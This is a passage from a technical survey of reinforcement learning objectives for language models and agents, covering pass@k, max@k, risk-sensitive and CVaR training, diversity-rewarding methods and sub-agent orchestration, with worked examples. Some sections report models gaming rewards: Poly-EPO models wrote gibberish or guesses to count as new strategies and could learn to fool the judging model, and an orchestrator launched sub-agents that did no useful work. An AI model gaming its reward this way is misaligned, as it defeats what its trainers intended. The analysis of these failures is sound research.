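| 500 | 67.7% | 85.5% | −0.25 |

Pass@8 rose by 1.65 percentage points, and pass@1 fell by 2.40. The last column gives the cosine between the direction that would improve pass@1 and the direction that would improve pass@8. A cosine of 1 means the directions are the same, and a negative cosine means that a small step towards a better pass@8 makes pass@1 worse.

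Although the two gradients point the same way for any single prompt, they can conflict across prompts. Barakat and colleagues explain this conflict by *prompt interference*. All prompts share the model's weights, so an update that raises the success rate on one prompt can lower it on another. Two prompts interfere negatively if the gradients of their success probabilities have a negative inner product.

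For each prompt x, Barakat and colleagues define an agreement score a(x), the inner product of that prompt's gradient with the gradient of average pass@1, written ∇J₁. The score is negative if improving the prompt tends to lower average accuracy. With w(x) for the pass@k weight, the inner product of the two overall gradients is

⟨∇J_k, ∇J₁⟩ = E[w] · ‖∇J₁‖² + cov(w, a)

The first term cannot be negative, so the gradients conflict exactly when the covariance is negative enough to outweigh it. This happens when the prompts with the largest weights tend to be those whose gradients oppose the rest.

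For example, suppose a model has one adjustable number and two prompts, an easy one it solves 90% of the time and a hard one it solves 10% of the time. Raising the number by 0.01 raises the probability of solving the easy prompt by 0.02 and lowers the probability of solving the hard one by 0.01, so the gradients of the two probabilities are +2 and −1.

- The pass@1 gradient is the average, +0.5. The agreement scores are 2 × 0.5 = 1 for the easy prompt and −1 × 0.5 = −0.5 for the hard one.
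- With k = 8, the weights are almost 0 and 3.83, with an average of 1.91. The pass@8 gradient is (0 × 2 − 3.83 × 1)/2 = −1.91, the opposite direction.
- In the formula, the first term is 1.91 × 0.25 = 0.48 and the covariance is −1.43. The inner product is −0.96.

Lowering the number by 0.01 raises pass@8 by about 0.019 and reduces pass@1 by 0.005. The loss on the easy prompt barely affects pass@8, because eight attempts still solve that prompt almost every time. For any k, pass@1 and pass@k can conflict only if a change that hurts the easy prompt helps a hard one. A larger k can make the conflict worse because it puts even more of the weight on the hardest prompts.

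Barakat and colleagues also measured agreement scores in two larger models. For each model, they started with 2,000 MATH problems and kept only those it solved very rarely or nearly always. This left 86 hard and 464 easy problems for the 8-billion-parameter model. Its average agreement score was 0.0028, but the pass@k weights changed it to −0.0011. In the 7-billion-parameter model, 29 hard problems outweighed 627 easy ones. Dropping the problems of medium difficulty makes a conflict easier to find, and these measurements used only the gradients of the model's final hidden layer. The 500-step training run had neither restriction, but it covered only one small model, one benchmark and one value of k.

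### What could reconcile the two results

In *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, Walder and Karkhanis (2025) found both effects with a single method. They sampled 16 answers per prompt and trained with different values of k. Each cell shows pass@1 and then pass@16, in percent.

| Model and task | Trained with k = 1 | Trained with k = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, MATH | 22.2, 42.6 | 20.7, 48.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 51.2, 56.8 | 48.6, 61.9 |
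| Llama 3.1 8B, programming | 67.4, 72.8 | 63.6, 79.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, ARC-AGI-1 | 2.0, 8.2 | 26.7, 44.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC-AGI-1 | 3.3, 8.0 | 29.7, 43.1 |

Walder and Karkhanis used an easy subset of ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles. Ordinary training stalled on this subset. Over the whole run, Gemma found a correct answer at least once for only 12% of the training puzzles, compared with 84% when it trained with k = 8. On MATH and programming, where ordinary training worked, training with k = 8 reduced pass@1 by 1.5 to 4 points.

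The results therefore probably differ largely because ordinary training had stalled in some cases and not in others. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the models that gained most in pass@1 were doing poorly at mazes and puzzles after ordinary training. Barakat and colleagues began with a model that was right 70% of the time. At that success rate (p = 0.7), the pass@8 weight is 0.002, so the objective does very little to preserve what the model already does well. But a low starting score does not guarantee a gain, since Llama 3.2 3B did no better at single-answer mathematics after Pass@k Training than after ordinary training.

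How the advantage is calculated may also matter. Without division by σ, a prompt with p = 0.1 gets about 2,200 times the weight of one with p = 0.7. Chen and colleagues divide by σ, which is tiny for easy prompts, and in large groups this cuts the ratio to about 36. That should reduce the conflict, though neither paper tests this. The papers also differ in what they compare, since Barakat and colleagues measure the loss against the model before training, while Chen and colleagues compare two trained models.

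A designer can also change the objective during training. Walder and Karkhanis used k = 8 for the first 1,500 steps and k = 1 afterwards. The final model matched ordinary training on pass@1 and beat it at every larger k they tested. Chen and colleagues likewise got gains from a second stage of ordinary training. Another compromise is to use an objective based on exponentials of the reward, which can be adjusted continuously between the average and the maximum.

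### Graded rewards: max@k

Many tasks have more than two outcomes, such as a program that passes only some of its tests. Walder and Karkhanis therefore also train on *max@k*, the expected highest reward among k answers. To estimate it from n answers, they sort the rewards from lowest to highest and weight the i-th reward by C(i − 1, k − 1)/C(n, k), the share of groups of k answers in which it is the highest.

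Suppose four programs pass 10%, 30%, 50% and 90% of their tests. With k = 2, the weights are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6, so max@2 is about 0.67, while the average reward is 0.45.

Several formulas turn these rewards into advantages that give the correct gradient on average. The one that Walder and Karkhanis used in their experiments measures how much an answer raises the maximum of a group when it joins. This cannot be negative, so the update pushes up even mediocre answers, and good ones only stand out by getting a larger push. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, show that this makes the updates noisier than they need to be. They propose

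Aᵢ = uᵢ − vᵢ

where uᵢ is the average maximum over all groups of k that contain answer i, and vᵢ is the average maximum over all groups of k that do not. These advantages always add up to zero.

| Tests passed | Ordinary advantage (before division) | Gain in the maximum | u − v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.35 | 0 | −0.20 |
| 30% | −0.15 | 0.07 | −0.20 |
| 50% | +0.05 | 0.20 | −0.07 |
| 90% | +0.45 | 0.60 | +0.47 |

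The third program is above average but gets a negative advantage under u − v, because it is rarely the better of a pair. For right-or-wrong answers, Takashiro and colleagues show that the analytical advantage of Chen and colleagues differs from u − v only in scale. In the earlier example with one correct answer out of four, u − v is +1 for the correct answer and −0.33 for each wrong one, as before.

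Takashiro and colleagues compared their method, MaxPO, with Walder and Karkhanis's method on five mathematics benchmarks. On Llama 3.2 3B, the estimated variance of MaxPO's updates was 77.4% lower at the end of training. MaxPO's average pass@256 was 2.4% higher on that model and 5.2% higher on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. GRPO remained competitive when the model had only a few attempts.

Like the maximum scheme for the doors, max@k can hide penalties. If the worst program in the example scored −100 instead of 0.1, perhaps because it erased a disk, none of the numbers in the last column would change, because the estimate gives zero weight to the k − 1 lowest rewards. With 16 answers and k = 8, the seven worst could have any scores without changing the estimate, as long as they remained the worst. The program that erased the disk would still get a negative advantage, but no larger than if it had only failed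 most of the tests. Under ordinary training, the same penalty would dominate the update.

Walder and Karkhanis use a small example to show how training on the best of k samples encourages risk. A policy samples a number x from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, and learns only where to centre the distribution. The reward is x² for x between 0 and 1 and zero outside that range, so the highest rewards come from getting close to 1 without going over. With k = 1, the best centre is about 0.86, and roughly one sample in twelve overshoots. With k = 8, the best centre is about 0.97, and more than one sample in three overshoots. If each sample were a real robot and 1 marked the edge of a cliff, over four times as many robots would fall with k = 8 as with k = 1.

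### Samples that cannot coordinate

As with the parallel agents of Parisotto and colleagues, only one answer in a group needs to succeed, so the others can fail without lowering the group's reward. But those agents could learn fixed roles, whereas a language model generates every answer from the same prompt with the same weights, and without access to the other answers.

With two equally likely methods, independent answers reach a pass@2 of at most 75%, while two agents that had each learned a different method would reach 100%. The same gap appears with ten doors, where ten independent samples of one policy succeed at most 65% of the time, the rate for opening doors at random, however long pass@10 training lasts. This limit follows from the formula 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which assumes independence. Takashiro and colleagues also derive their advantages for independent samples and leave answers that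 depend on one another to future work.

Independent samples also tend to repeat the same mistakes. *Free Lunch for Pass@k?* (2026) found this in diffusion language models, which refine a whole text in steps instead of writing it word by word. Its method, ODD, gives the samples a limited form of coordination without further training, by penalising an answer during sampling for resembling earlier answers in the batch. With ODD, the share of problems solved kept rising for longer as the number of answers grew.

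A model can also write several answers in a single output, so each can take the earlier ones into account. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) trains models to do this. On a medical diagnosis task, ten outputs with three answers each contained more distinct diagnoses than thirty separate answers from a model trained to give one at a time. Other researchers keep the answers separate and reward the set for both variety and success.

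## Objectives between the average reward and the maximum

Training on the best of eight answers gives almost no weight to a prompt that the model already solves half the time, and this can cost it single-answer accuracy. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, use an objective that can stop anywhere between the average and the maximum. (They are a different team from the one behind LaMer.) The objective is

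J = (1/b) · log E[exp(b·r)]

where r is the reward of an answer, E is the average over the policy's answers, and b is a number the designer chooses. It has three limits:

- **b near 0.** The objective becomes the average reward. For small b it is roughly E[r] + (b/2)·Var[r], an expansion that Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Expectation*, use to explain the sign of b. A positive b adds a bonus for spread-out rewards and a negative b subtracts a penalty.
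- **b large and positive.** The exponential of the highest reward swamps all the others. If the policy gets that reward with probability p, J is close to r_max + (log p)/b, which approaches r_max.
- **b large and negative.** The lowest reward dominates in the same way, and J approaches the minimum.

For example, an agent might open one of three doors at random, receiving a reward of +0.1 a third of the time and −1 otherwise. Doing nothing is worth 0 for every value of b.

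| b | −100 | −10 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of opening a random door | −1.00 | −0.96 | −0.75 | −0.63 | −0.49 | −0.01 | +0.05 | +0.09 |

When b is about 11 or more, opening a door is better than doing nothing, even if there is no later episode in which to use the information. A positive b therefore makes the agent favor gambles, whether or not it learns anything from them.

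### Deriving the advantage

The gradient of log E[exp(b·r)] is the gradient of the expectation divided by the expectation itself. The usual policy-gradient step then gives each answer the weight (1/b) · exp(b·r) / E[exp(b·r)]. These weights average 1/b, and subtracting that constant as a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The result is the advantage

A = (1/b) · ( exp(b·r) / E[exp(b·r)] − 1 )

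In practice, the average over the group of sampled answers replaces E. As b goes to 0, A becomes the reward minus the group average. Jiang and colleagues leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so "ordinary" below means this difference.

Suppose b = 2 and one of eight answers is correct. The exponentials are 7.39 for the correct answer and 1 for each of the others, and they average 1.80. The correct answer gets (7.39/1.80 − 1)/2 = 1.55, and each wrong one gets (1/1.80 − 1)/2 = −0.22.

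| Correct answers out of 8 | Ordinary (correct, wrong) | b = 2 (correct, wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.88, −0.13 | +1.55, −0.22 |
| 4 | +0.50, −0.50 | +0.38, −0.38 |
| 7 | +0.13, −0.88 | +0.06, −0.42 |

With right-or-wrong rewards, both advantages in a row change by the same factor, as they did in pass@k training, so again only the weight of each prompt changes. For a prompt that the model solves with probability p, the weight is

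(eᵇ − 1) / ( b · (1 + p(eᵇ − 1)) )

With b = 2, the weight falls from about 3.2 for the hardest prompts to 0.43 for prompts the model always solves. The pass@8 weight falls from 8 to zero over the same range.

Even an extreme b keeps some weight on easy prompts. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *CurveRL* that the weight approaches 1/p if the gradient is multiplied by b to stop it from vanishing. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with MaxRL, which approximates this weighting, and compared it with GRPO on five mathematics benchmarks. MaxRL averaged 16.9% on pass@1 and 37.7% on pass@64, while GRPO averaged 16.1% and 32.6%. Sun and colleagues argue that no weighting is best in general, because the choice depends on the designer's attitude to risk.

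With graded rewards, b also changes which answers training reinforces. In the earlier example of programs that pass 10%, 30%, 50% and 90% of their tests, the third program's ordinary advantage is +0.05. With b = 2, its advantage is −0.04, so training discourages this program even though it is slightly better than average.

### Getting away from a second-best answer

Discouraging such answers can help a policy that has settled on a mediocre one. Jiang and colleagues built a bandit with 100 levers, each with a fixed reward. The best lever paid 1.0, and a separate peak paid 0.6. The policy started out concentrated on the 0.6 lever, much as a pretrained language model starts out strongly favouring some answers. It stayed at 0.6 when b was below 4, including at b = 0, and reached 1.0 when b was 4 or higher.

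An ordinary update can provably make the best action less likely. In a softmax policy, an action's score changes in proportion to its advantage times its current probability. The score of a common action that is slightly above average can therefore rise more than the score of a rare action that is far above average. Because probabilities must add up to 1, the rare action can then become less likely.

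For example, suppose three levers give rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0, and the policy pulls them with probabilities of 1%, 90% and 9%. The average reward is 0.55, so the ordinary advantages are +0.45, +0.05 and −0.55. Multiplying the first two by their probabilities gives 0.0045 and 0.045, so the second-best lever gains ten times as much as the best. The table shows the best lever's probability after one exact update with step size 1.

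| b | 0 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the best lever | 0.969% | 1.003% | 1.040% | 1.102% | 1.018% |

Jiang and colleagues prove that any b of at least (1/Δ) · log(1/p*) raises the best action's probability, where Δ is the reward gap between the best and second-best actions and p* is the best action's current probability. In the example this bound is 11.5, although 4 is already enough. The bound would only triple if the best lever's probability were ten thousand times smaller, but it would double if the reward gap were halved.

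The last column illustrates another of their results, that raising b beyond some point slows learning. Once the best action dominates the average of the exponentials, its advantage is about (1/b)(1/p* − 1), so raising b further only shrinks the step.

These results describe exact updates, in which every action contributes. In the example, a sampled batch of 16 pulls would include the best lever only 15% of the time, and a larger b cannot help when the batch doesn't include that lever.

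### Results with language models

Jiang and colleagues used their method, RS-GRPO, to train five open models on mathematics problems, with 16 answers per prompt and a reward of 1 for a correct answer. They tested it on MATH500 and on five sets of 30 or 40 competition problems: AIME 2024 and 2025, HMMT 2024 and 2025, and CMIMC 2025. Each cell below gives pass@1 and then pass@32, in percent, averaged over the six benchmarks.

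| Model and training set | Untrained | GRPO | RS-GRPO, b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DeepMath | 6.7, 30.5 | 21.4, 37.5 | 21.3, 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DeepMath | 4.9, 28.7 | 26.6, 45.3 | 28.6, 48.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO | 4.9, 28.7 | 24.5, 40.0 | 26.4, 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH | 4.9, 28.7 | 23.7, 41.8 | 24.8, 43.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, MATH | 14.8, 38.4 | 27.7, 48.1 | 30.3, 53.1 |

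RS-GRPO raised pass@32 by 1.6 to 5 points over GRPO, and pass@1 held steady or improved. Jiang and colleagues also ran Chen and colleagues' Pass@k Training, with k = 4, on the 7-billion-parameter model and DeepMath. It scored 26.3% on pass@1, which was worse than RS-GRPO, and 49.8% on pass@32, which was slightly better. This fits the difference in how the two methods weight easy prompts.

The gains came from solving more problems, though the model became a little less reliable on easy ones. Of the problems in the five competition sets, 8% went from never solved under GRPO to solved in up to 40% of attempts under RS-GRPO, while 3% went the other way. Another 3% went from always solved to sometimes missed, and 1% went from sometimes missed to always solved.

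RS-GRPO did not always increase the number of problems a model could solve. Llama 3.1 8B solved 89.6% of MATH500 problems within 32 attempts before training, 78.4% after GRPO and 83.8% after RS-GRPO, so RS-GRPO made the decline smaller but did not prevent it. Qwen2.5-7B also failed to beat its untrained version when both had many attempts. Jiang and colleagues suspect that in such cases the best policy is too far from the starting one.

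None of the schedules tested for changing b during training beat a fixed b = 2 on pass@1. These included starting with a high b and lowering it, and using a larger b for harder prompts.

Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, found that adjusting b did help, but they had a different goal. They train a model on a single scientific or engineering problem and keep only the best solution it produces, so a poor average does not matter. In one test, the model had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The best program ran in 1,203 microseconds with an adaptive b, 1,484 with b fixed at 2, 1,986 with training on average reward, and 2,061 without training. These are the best results of individual runs, so luck may explain part of the differences.

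The effect of b also depends on the size of the reward differences. The difference between a right and a wrong answer is always 1, but in a search for faster programs, the improvements shrink as the programs get better. If two rewards are 1.00 and 1.01, their exponentials differ by only 2% at b = 2, so they have almost the same effect on training. At b = 200, the larger exponential is more than seven times the smaller.

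### Severe penalties saturate

Because an exponential is always positive, the formula implies that for positive b the advantage can never fall below −1/b, however bad the outcome. This is a deduction, since none of these experiments gave large penalties for harmful actions.

With b = 2 the floor is −0.5. Suppose seven of eight answers are correct and the eighth is wrong, with a reward of 0. Its advantage is −0.42. If that answer also deletes the user's files and the designer sets its reward at −1, the advantage is −0.49, and with a reward of −100 it is −0.50. Training still discourages the answer, but hardly more than an ordinary mistake. The simple difference from the average would be −88. (GRPO's division by the standard deviation hides the size of the penalty as well, giving the eighth answer −2.65 in all three cases.)

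For negative b, the advantages of good outcomes saturate instead. With b = −2, no success can have an advantage above +0.5. A single wrong answer among eight has an advantage of −1.55, equal in size and opposite in sign to that of a single correct answer at b = 2. If the wrong answer's reward drops to −100, its advantage falls to −3.5, the lowest possible value in a group of eight.

The same asymmetry affects which policy scores highest under each objective. Suppose a risky policy earns 1 in 99% of rollouts and −100 in the rest, while a safe policy always earns 0.5.

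| Objective | Value of the risky policy | Preferred policy |
|---|---|---|
| b = 2 | +0.995 | risky |
| average | −0.01 | safe |
| b = −2 | −97.7 | safe |

At b = 2, a 1% chance of disaster lowers the objective by at most 0.005, however large the penalty, so raising the penalty from −100 to −1,000,000 would change almost nothing. If −100 stands for a destroyed robot, an agent maximising this objective would destroy one robot in every hundred rollouts rather than give up half a point of reward.

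### Training on the worst outcomes

Designers who worry about rare disasters often train on the worst returns instead. The usual measure is *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average return over the worst fraction of rollouts. At a level of 10%, the risky policy above scores −9.1, because the worst tenth of its rollouts contains all of the disasters. CVaR has no lower bound, so doubling the penalty roughly doubles the loss.

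In *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues name driving, robotic surgery and finance as areas that need such caution. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) applies CVaR to language models, training a model that takes the risk level as an input. Lower levels are meant to produce more conservative answers.

This caution can reduce exploration. The standard CVaR update uses only the worst rollouts and weights each by how far it falls below the cut-off, so it discards every success. Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success". In their test maze, the short route to the goal passes a spot where, one time in five, a guard demands a payment averaging 32 points, twice the reward for reaching the goal. A longer route avoids the guard. At one stage of standard CVaR training, 90% of rollouts reached neither the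 guard nor the goal and had the same low return, so none of the worst rollouts fell below the cut-off. Every weight was therefore zero, and learning stopped. Even an agent that found the long route would have had no influence on the update.

Luo and Delage (2026) reproduced the problem in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, using a maze where each step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 10. One square on the short route gives a random reward that also averages −1 but has a standard deviation of 30. They trained at a CVaR level of 10% with 20 rollouts per update, so only about two rollouts counted toward each update. Over ten training runs, plain CVaR training failed to learn a reasonable policy. When they added a second term that uses all 20 rollouts, the agent quickly settled on the long, predictable route.

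Plain CVaR training worked on another task in the same study, balancing a pendulum, where it learned slowly but stayed out of the region with noisy rewards. The loss of exploration therefore depends on the task, and a method that also learns from good rollouts can avoid much of it.

Greenberg and colleagues instead start by training on all rollouts and gradually narrow to the worst ones. On a real robot, the agent would then be least cautious at the start, when it is also least competent. With or without this schedule, CVaR training is meant to produce a careful final policy and does not by itself limit harm during training.

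One result suggests that caution does not always reduce exploration. *RiskPO* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trains language models on bundles of five mathematics questions, giving extra weight to the 20% of bundles with the lowest scores and ignoring the gains from the top 20%. On the MATH benchmark, this risk-averse version improved from 52% to 56% after the first 50 steps. A risk-seeking version, which favoured the highest-scoring bundles, reached 54%, and its entropy fell sharply.

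Jiang and colleagues got their gains from a *risk-seeking* objective, but the two methods have a similar effect because both give more weight to hard questions. Jiang and colleagues do this by favouring the best of several answers to one question, and Ren and colleagues do it by favouring the worst-scoring bundles of different questions. The low scores in RiskPO come from difficult mathematics, whereas those in the mazes come from gambles that went wrong or from never reaching the goal.

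## Rewarding a group for variety as well as success

When answers are graded only as right or wrong, pass@k training never gives a wrong answer a positive advantage, even if it tries a promising new method. *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (Hamid, Orney and colleagues, 2025) proposes scoring a whole group of rollouts for variety as well as success, so a failed rollout can gain from being different from the others.

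### One score for the whole set

Their framework, *set reinforcement learning*, samples n rollouts independently from one policy and gives the whole set a single score f. Every rollout in the set then gets the same advantage,

A = f(τ₁, …, τₙ) − b

where τ₁ to τₙ are the rollouts and b is the average score of sets sampled from the same policy.

If f is the average return of the set, scoring whole sets changes nothing, because the policy with the highest expected score is also the policy with the highest expected return. Hamid and colleagues therefore reserve the term for scores that make a rollout's value depend on the other rollouts in the set. The maximum return is one such score, because a second success adds nothing to a set that already contains one.

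Their own score, the *polychromic* (many-coloured) objective, is a product:

f = (average return of the set) × d

where d measures diversity. Both factors lie between 0 and 1. In the experiments, d is the share of rollouts in the set that differ from one another, and it is 0 if all of them are alike.

Suppose an agent has to reach a goal in a building, and a success has a return of 1. The table shows the scores for some possible sets of four rollouts.

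| Set of four rollouts | Average return | d | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four successes by the usual route | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Three successes by the usual route, one failure by another | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Two successes and two failures, all by different routes | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Four failures by different routes | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Four successes by different routes | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The sets in the first two rows could come from one batch of eight rollouts. The average score of the two sets is about 0.19, so every rollout in the second set gets an advantage of +0.19, including the failure, and the four successes in the first set get −0.19. Ordinary training would subtract the average return of 0.875 from each rollout's return, giving the failure −0.875 and each success +0.125.

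This incentive can lower the success rate. Suppose there are two routes and only one ever reaches the goal. If the policy takes that route with probability p, the expected score of a set of four is 0.5 × (p − p⁴), which is highest when p is about 0.63. A policy that maximised this score would therefore take the failing route 37% of the time. Hamid and colleagues prove more generally that, in one-step tasks, once a successful action is probable enough, the objective discourages making it more probable. This loss disappears if enough different routes succeed, because the set can then be varied without containing failures.

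Because returns cannot go below 0, the objective also penalizes harm no more than any other failure. A rollout that wrecks the robot scores no worse than one that gets lost, so the failure in the second row would still get +0.19 if it had wrecked the robot.

### Polychromic PPO in grid worlds

The method needs several rollouts from the same situation to compare sets fairly. Polychromic PPO starts with eight rollouts, picks two points along each, returns the environment to those points and runs eight more rollouts from each one. It forms four sets of four from each group of eight. The resulting advantage applies at the branching point. In the grid worlds, it also applies for the next five steps, because ordinary updates at those steps could undo the exploration. At all other steps, the method uses PPO's usual advantages. It also penalises the policy for moving far from the one that collected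 the data. Without this penalty, performance collapsed on some tasks.

Hamid and colleagues tested the method on grid worlds with several rooms, in which agents follow instructions such as picking up a key. They trained the policies first on expert demonstrations and then on 50 fixed layouts per task. Two rollouts counted as different if the agent visited a different set of rooms in each. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three training runs. The bonus in the fourth column rewards rarely tried actions.

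| Task | Before training | REINFORCE | REINFORCE with bonus | PPO | Polychromic PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goto | 34.2 | 73.0 | 73.4 | 46.2 | 80.2 |
| Pickup | 21.4 | 39.8 | 56.0 | 33.4 | 63.2 |
| Synthseq | 20.2 | 45.4 | 47.8 | 32.2 | 47.0 |
| Bosslevel | 20.6 | 33.4 | 36.4 | 38.8 | 45.2 |
| Four Rooms | 70.4 | 89.6 | 92.6 | 89.2 | 92.4 |

Polychromic PPO's variety therefore did not lower its success rate, at least in tasks that the policies were still far from mastering. The share of layouts it could solve also kept rising until about 80 attempts, while the other methods levelled off at around 20. With many attempts, REINFORCE solved fewer layouts than the policy it had started from.

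Rewarding variety helped most when the researchers moved the starting point to another room. On Goto, polychromic PPO then succeeded in 60.6% of first attempts, compared with 41.3% for the best baseline. On Four Rooms, polychromic PPO still succeeded in 88.7%, but ordinary PPO dropped to 15.3%.

The method has to return the environment to earlier states, so it suits simulators better than physical robots. Counting rooms made diversity easy to measure, but Hamid and colleagues note that a good measure is harder to design for tasks such as continuous control.

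### Poly-EPO: each answer's contribution

Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Poly-EPO*, adapted the objective to language models without the branching rollouts. For each prompt, the model writes eight answers, and the program scores all 70 possible sets of four. Each answer y then gets an advantage based on its marginal contribution:

A(y) = (average score of the sets that contain y) − (average score of all sets)

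This number replaces the advantage in a standard method such as GRPO. Averaging over all sets reduces noise, as in the analytical version of Pass@k Training.

To measure diversity, a second language model reads the eight answers together and groups them by strategy, based on their overall approach and key intermediate steps. To solve an equation with absolute values, one answer might split it into cases and another might square both sides. Two answers that use the same method are grouped together even if one contains an arithmetic mistake. A set's diversity is its number of strategies divided by four, so a set of four answers that share a strategy scores 0.25 here, not 0.

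Suppose seven answers are correct and use the usual method, while the eighth is wrong and uses another. Half of the 70 sets contain the eighth answer and score 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. The other half score 1 × 0.25 = 0.25, so the average is 0.3125. The wrong answer gets an advantage of +0.06, and each correct one gets about −0.01.

Orney and colleagues compare this with the more common approach of adding a diversity bonus to each answer's own reward:

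reward = r + λd

Here r is 1 for a correct answer, d is higher for answers with rarer strategies, and λ sets the size of the bonus. With λ = 0.5, the wrong answer in the example would get an advantage of −0.45 under their version of this bonus. Its advantage would be positive only if λ were above about 1.02, but then an unusual wrong answer would score higher than a familiar correct one on every prompt. A fixed bonus also loses its effect as the model improves, because the average reward that wrong answers must exceed rises.

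Because Poly-EPO multiplies success by variety, every set scores zero if all eight answers are wrong, and the model learns nothing from the prompt, however varied the answers were. Poly-EPO therefore encourages exploration only on problems that the model already solves occasionally. Adding a bonus for variety instead would still affect the other problems.

### Results of Poly-EPO

Orney and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 53,000 mathematics problems, using Poly-EPO, GRPO, or GRPO with the added bonus. On six sets of test problems, Poly-EPO improved pass@k by up to 20%. By 32 attempts per problem, the untrained model had begun to overtake both GRPO versions. Poly-EPO also did as well or better when the researchers took the most common of many answers as the final one, even though its answers agreed with one another less often.

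During training, the number of different strategies among correct answers fell under GRPO after about 200 steps, stayed roughly flat with the bonus, and rose steadily under Poly-EPO. This is weaker evidence than the test scores, because the small model that counted the strategies also supplied Poly-EPO's reward. The objective also may not account for the whole difference from GRPO, because GRPO averaged the training signal over the length of each answer and Poly-EPO did not.

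In two smaller tasks with unlimited correct solutions, Poly-EPO found more than five times as many successful strategies as GRPO. But in one of them, every different pair of numbers that satisfied an equation counted as a strategy. A model can produce many such pairs by one method, so that result shows varied output more than varied reasoning.

### Gibberish that counts as a new strategy

Orney and colleagues found that models sometimes exploited the reward by guessing an answer without any reasoning or by writing unintelligible text. Under the scoring in the example above, if gibberish counted as a strategy, replacing one of four similar correct answers with gibberish would raise the set's score from 0.25 to 0.375.

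Orney and colleagues therefore told the judging model to put gibberish answers in a separate group, which the diversity count ignores. The set with gibberish then scores 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.19, which removes the incentive to include it. This works only if the judge detects the gibberish, and they acknowledge that a model could still learn to fool it. The judge's instructions also determine which differences count as diversity. For the mathematics problems, answers that solve the problem by writing code go in the same group as gibberish.

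*SPIRAL* (Hamid, Orney and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, drops the diversity measure. The model writes several answers, reads a set of them, and then writes a final answer. The set's score is the share of final answers that are correct, and the earlier answers get no reward of their own. This resembles the zero scheme for the doors, in which the explorers learned only from the success of the exploit policy. Variety now raises the score only if it helps the model reach a correct final answer, so gibberish has no value. With the same training compute, SPIRAL outperformed GRPO by up to 15% when the models could combine several answers at test time.

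### DPEPO: different actions in parallel copies

Poly-EPO's answers cannot influence one another while the model writes them. In *DPEPO*, one language model acts in up to four copies of a task and sees what happens in all of them, so it can deliberately choose different actions. When looking for a candle, for example, it went to a different shelf in each of three copies at the same time.

The whole run gets a reward of 1 if any copy reaches the goal, as under the maximum scheme. Each step also gets a reward between 0 and 2 for avoiding repetition. This step reward falls if the model repeats an action, within one copy or across copies, and also if it repeats an action in a situation where it has already tried it.

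The step reward does not simply add to the reward for success. DPEPO first calculates each run's advantage from its success, as GRPO does. In a successful run, it multiplies this advantage by the step reward. In a failed run, it multiplies by 2 minus the step reward. If six of eight runs succeed, each success has an advantage of +0.58 and each failure −1.73, which gives these values:

| Step reward | Step in a successful run | Step in a failed run |
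|---|---|---|
| 2 (no repetition) | +1.15 | 0 |
| 1.6 | +0.92 | −0.69 |
| 1 | +0.58 | −1.73 |

DPEPO neither penalizes nor reinforces a varied step in a failed run. This makes it more conservative than the polychromic objective, which can reinforce a failed run because it differs from the others. Neither method gives a training signal when every run fails.

The researchers tested DPEPO on text versions of household tasks (ALFWorld) and elementary science experiments (ScienceWorld). Before reinforcement learning, the model learned to imitate example runs with parallel actions. These are the average success rates for a 7-billion-parameter model:

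| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, one copy | 77.5% | 35.3% |
| RLVMR, the best earlier method | 91.6% | 47.5% |
| Parallel copies, imitation only | 95.7% | 58.9% |
| Parallel copies, no variety rewards | 97.5% | 60.6% |
| Full DPEPO | 98.2% | 61.4% |

Most of the improvement came from working in parallel and from the imitated examples. The two variety rewards together added less than one percentage point on each benchmark. On ScienceWorld, removing only one of them hurt performance more than removing both, so the small differences may be partly noise.

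DPEPO has no explicit penalty for using too many copies. Its developers argue that unnecessary copies lead to repeated actions, which lower the step reward, and can overfill the model's input, which counts as a failure. In training, the average stayed at about 2.2 actions per step. The model used roughly twice as many tokens as a conventional agent trained with GiGPO, but finished in 45 seconds instead of 71.

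### Kimi K2.5: learning when to delegate

DPEPO fixes the maximum number of copies in advance and gives them all the same task. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report for the open model of the same name, describes training a model to decide for itself when to divide up the work. This model, called the orchestrator, can create sub-agents, give each a part of the task, and use their results. According to Kimi's announcement, it can direct up to 100 sub-agents.

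The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

R = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

The first term rewards launching sub-agents, the second rewards the share of sub-agents that finish their assigned work, and the last scores the final result. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the first two terms count.

Without the extra rewards, training is prone to *serial collapse*, in which the orchestrator reverts to doing everything with a single agent. Rewarding it for launching sub-agents counters this but can lead to what the developers call *spurious parallelism*, in which it launches many sub-agents without dividing the task usefully.

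The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the orchestrator completes 50% of its tasks when it works alone, but only 40% when it divides them, because it is not yet good at delegating. The launch and finish rewards are each worth up to 0.2.

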